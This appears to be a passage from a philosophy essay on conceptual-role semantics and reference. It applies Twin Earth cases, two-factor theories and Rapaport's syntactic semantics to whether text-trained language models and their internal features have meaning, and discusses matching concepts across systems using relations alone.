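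Block and others respond by dividing meaning into two factors. One is the role inside the head, which Sally and her twin share. The other covers reference and truth, and differs between them. Two terms can also have the same reference but different roles. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same thing, but someone for whom they have different roles might accept that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does.

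This lets an inferentialist reasonably answer Newman's objection by saying that role was never meant to supply reference. But the shared factor is then not about anything by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that this factor is content in name only, since thoughts are true or false and mostly concern things outside the mind. A two-factor theory also has to explain why particular roles go with particular referents. The role of *cat* does not itself explain why a state with that role cannot refer to cherries.

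Gilbert Harman avoided the division by counting the perception of distant objects and action on them as part of the role, much like Sellars's entry and exit moves. Sally drinks H₂O and her twin drinks XYZ, so their words have different roles. A role that extends into the world in this way is often called "long-armed", while one that ends at the edge of the system is called "short-armed".

A long-armed role can handle both the teaspoon and Twin Earth cases. If penguins activate a feature and the teaspoon does not, the feature's role differs between the two assignments. But people can then be ignorant of what their own words mean, because part of the role of "water" depends on the liquid's chemistry, which Sally may know nothing about. Similarly, a complete record of a network's internals might leave part of a feature's role unknown, so researchers would also have to study where the network's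 inputs come from. This is odd, but it would be odder if the role were entirely internal, because then connecting the network's camera to a different scene would change nothing that matters to meaning.

### A model trained only on text

The disagreement matters in practice for language models trained only on text. Suppose writers on Earth and Twin Earth produced the same text before anyone knew chemistry. A model trained on Earth's text and a model trained on Twin Earth's with the same settings would be identical, so nothing inside them could make "water" refer to H₂O in one and XYZ in the other.

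Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have defended conceptual role as an account of meaning in language models. On this kind of view, the identical models could both have the concept *water* because they connect it with concepts such as rain, thirst and boiling. A two-factor theorist would say that the models have the internal factor, and would treat whether they have the other as a separate question. Harman's view is less favourable to the models because their only direct contact with the world is through tokens, so their entry moves start from the word "water" rather than the substance.

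The contact might still be indirect. Sally's word "arthritis" can refer to arthritis even if she has mistaken beliefs about it, because she defers to doctors. A model's words might inherit reference in a similar way from the people who wrote its training text, and the two planets had different writers. But this would explain only how the model's words refer, and a direction in a middle layer is not a word that any community uses.

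The same difference affects deflationism about truth, a popular way of making reference look unproblematic. Deflationists say that there is no deep relation for a theory of reference to explain, and that "'Cat' refers to cats" is trivially true. It is trivial because "cat" is a word in the language we are using to talk about it. "Feature 4,107 refers to cats" is not trivial, because we first have to translate the feature into our language, and that translation is in question.

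Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, defend text-based representations in another way. They argue that "words do not refer, speakers do." Someone can use "the red cat" for a cat with orange fur, a cat painted red or, in the right context, a car. A vector that summarises how people use the word "cat" therefore does not need to refer to cats to capture the word's meaning.

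But an inferentialist can't accept all of their defence, because they remove both reference and entailment from word meaning. In their view, the vector for "cat" captures a concept of the *word*, including that it is a common noun and rhymes with "hat". That concept leaves out the entailment from being a cat to being an animal, since being the word "cat" does not entail being the word "animal". Experiments can partly settle whether a language model's later features are still only about words. The swap from *Texas* to *California* changed an answer about capitals, which suggests that at least some features do more than record facts about words.

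Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, argues that internal relations are enough for understanding. He observes that we often understand one set of symbols by relating it to another that we already understand, but we must have understood that one somehow too. He concludes that this regress stops only if we understand some system through its internal connections.

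His example is Cassie, a computer program whose mind is a network of nodes. Cassie can connect "round" with having a curved surface, but she cannot compare the word with round things outside her network. Only an observer, Oscar, can say what her word denotes, and even he compares his representation of her word with his representation of the thing. Giving Cassie a camera would not change this, because the images would become more nodes in the network. By contrast, a patient who carries a technical message from a doctor to a dentist does not understand it, because the patient has nothing to connect it with. If having such connections is the standard for understanding, a text-trained model could understand a great deal.

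Rapaport accepts the gap that Newman pointed out but denies that understanding depends on closing it. His position is plausible if the aim is to explain what a model will write next, since Sally's model and her twin's would write the same things. But it is not enough for judging whether a model's statements are true. "Water contains hydrogen" could be true on one planet and false on the other, even if identical models wrote it.

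According to Havlík (2023) in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Anders Søgaard takes a compromise position that language models can acquire inferential meaning and, under certain conditions, referential meaning, but that pointing at things remains a crucial part of understanding a language. Havlík thinks that even mechanical rule-following has some minimal meaning, because a computer must identify a symbol and its position. This is a very low bar, since a program can identify the token "left" without any means of distinguishing left from right.

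### Matching two systems by relations alone

Though relations can't determine reference in principle, they may be a good guide to it in practice. One way to find out is to take two systems, hide the labels, and try to match their items using only the relations within each. In the earlier comparison of colour networks, the inputs had already matched the states, so we knew which corner of each triangle was red. Without the inputs, we have only the distances:

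| Network | Red to yellow | Yellow to blue | Red to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Of the six ways to pair the three colours, one makes every distance agree but gets two colours wrong. It pairs yellow with yellow, red in X with blue in Z, and blue in X with red in Z. The correct pairing fits the distances less well, so a method that used only distances would choose the wrong pairing and could not detect the error.

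Larger systems have more distances between concepts to match. Twenty concepts have 190, and a wrong pairing is unlikely to fit them all by accident. Regular arrangements, however, are ambiguous at any size. If the days of the week formed a perfectly even circle, distances alone would allow 14 equally good pairings between two models, because we could start with any of the seven days and go round in either direction. Knowing that Monday corresponds to Monday would leave two pairings, and knowing one more day would leave one. The uneven gaps between days in a real model such as Llama 3.1 8B could also identify the right pairing, but only if the other model has similar gaps.

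Goldstone and Rogosky simulated such matching in 2002 with concepts in two systems. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated between text embedding spaces without any paired examples. In these spaces, a model represents each piece of text as a vector. Their result shows that relations can guide translation without a dictionary, and it suggests that systems with enough structure have few of the symmetries that made *left* and *right* interchangeable.

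Matching points between two models' spaces does not refute Newman's objection. Text models learn from similar writing about the same world, so their spaces share an arrangement that a method can find. That shared history, which is not one of the relations inside either space, explains why corresponding points are likely to be about the same things. Models trained on text from Earth and Twin Earth would match perfectly, and the method would pair "water" with "water" even though the two words refer to different liquids.

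The method also assumes that there is a match to find. Suppose three towns are 300, 400 and 500 kilometres apart. These distances are in the same proportions as those between the colours in Network X, so a method that ignores scale would pair red with one of the towns. To find out whether a good fit means anything, researchers could run the method on systems that learned about unrelated subjects and check that the fit is clearly worse. But a poor fit there would show only that the method can detect a common source.

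A good fit also does not guarantee a single translation. Calvo Garzon argues that the available similarity measures allow several translations from one network to another. He is defending Quine's claim that two linguists could write incompatible translation manuals for an unknown language. Both manuals would fit all the evidence, and nothing would make one of them correct. The results of matching do not require a claim as radical as Quine's. But where networks differ over symmetrical or sparsely connected concepts, several translations may well fit equally well.

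Rapaport quotes a more optimistic claim by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum about CYC, a very large database of common-sense facts. They said that if someone renamed every term G001, G002 and so on, we could work out what each name must be, "using our knowledge of the world". They are probably right, at least for the well-connected terms, but the method relies on that knowledge. Someone who recognises G001 as *penguin* has matched the database with their own beliefs, which are already about penguins. Researchers who label a feature by its role do the same thing, so their success is good evidence for the label, but it doesn't show that the role alone gave the feature its meaning.
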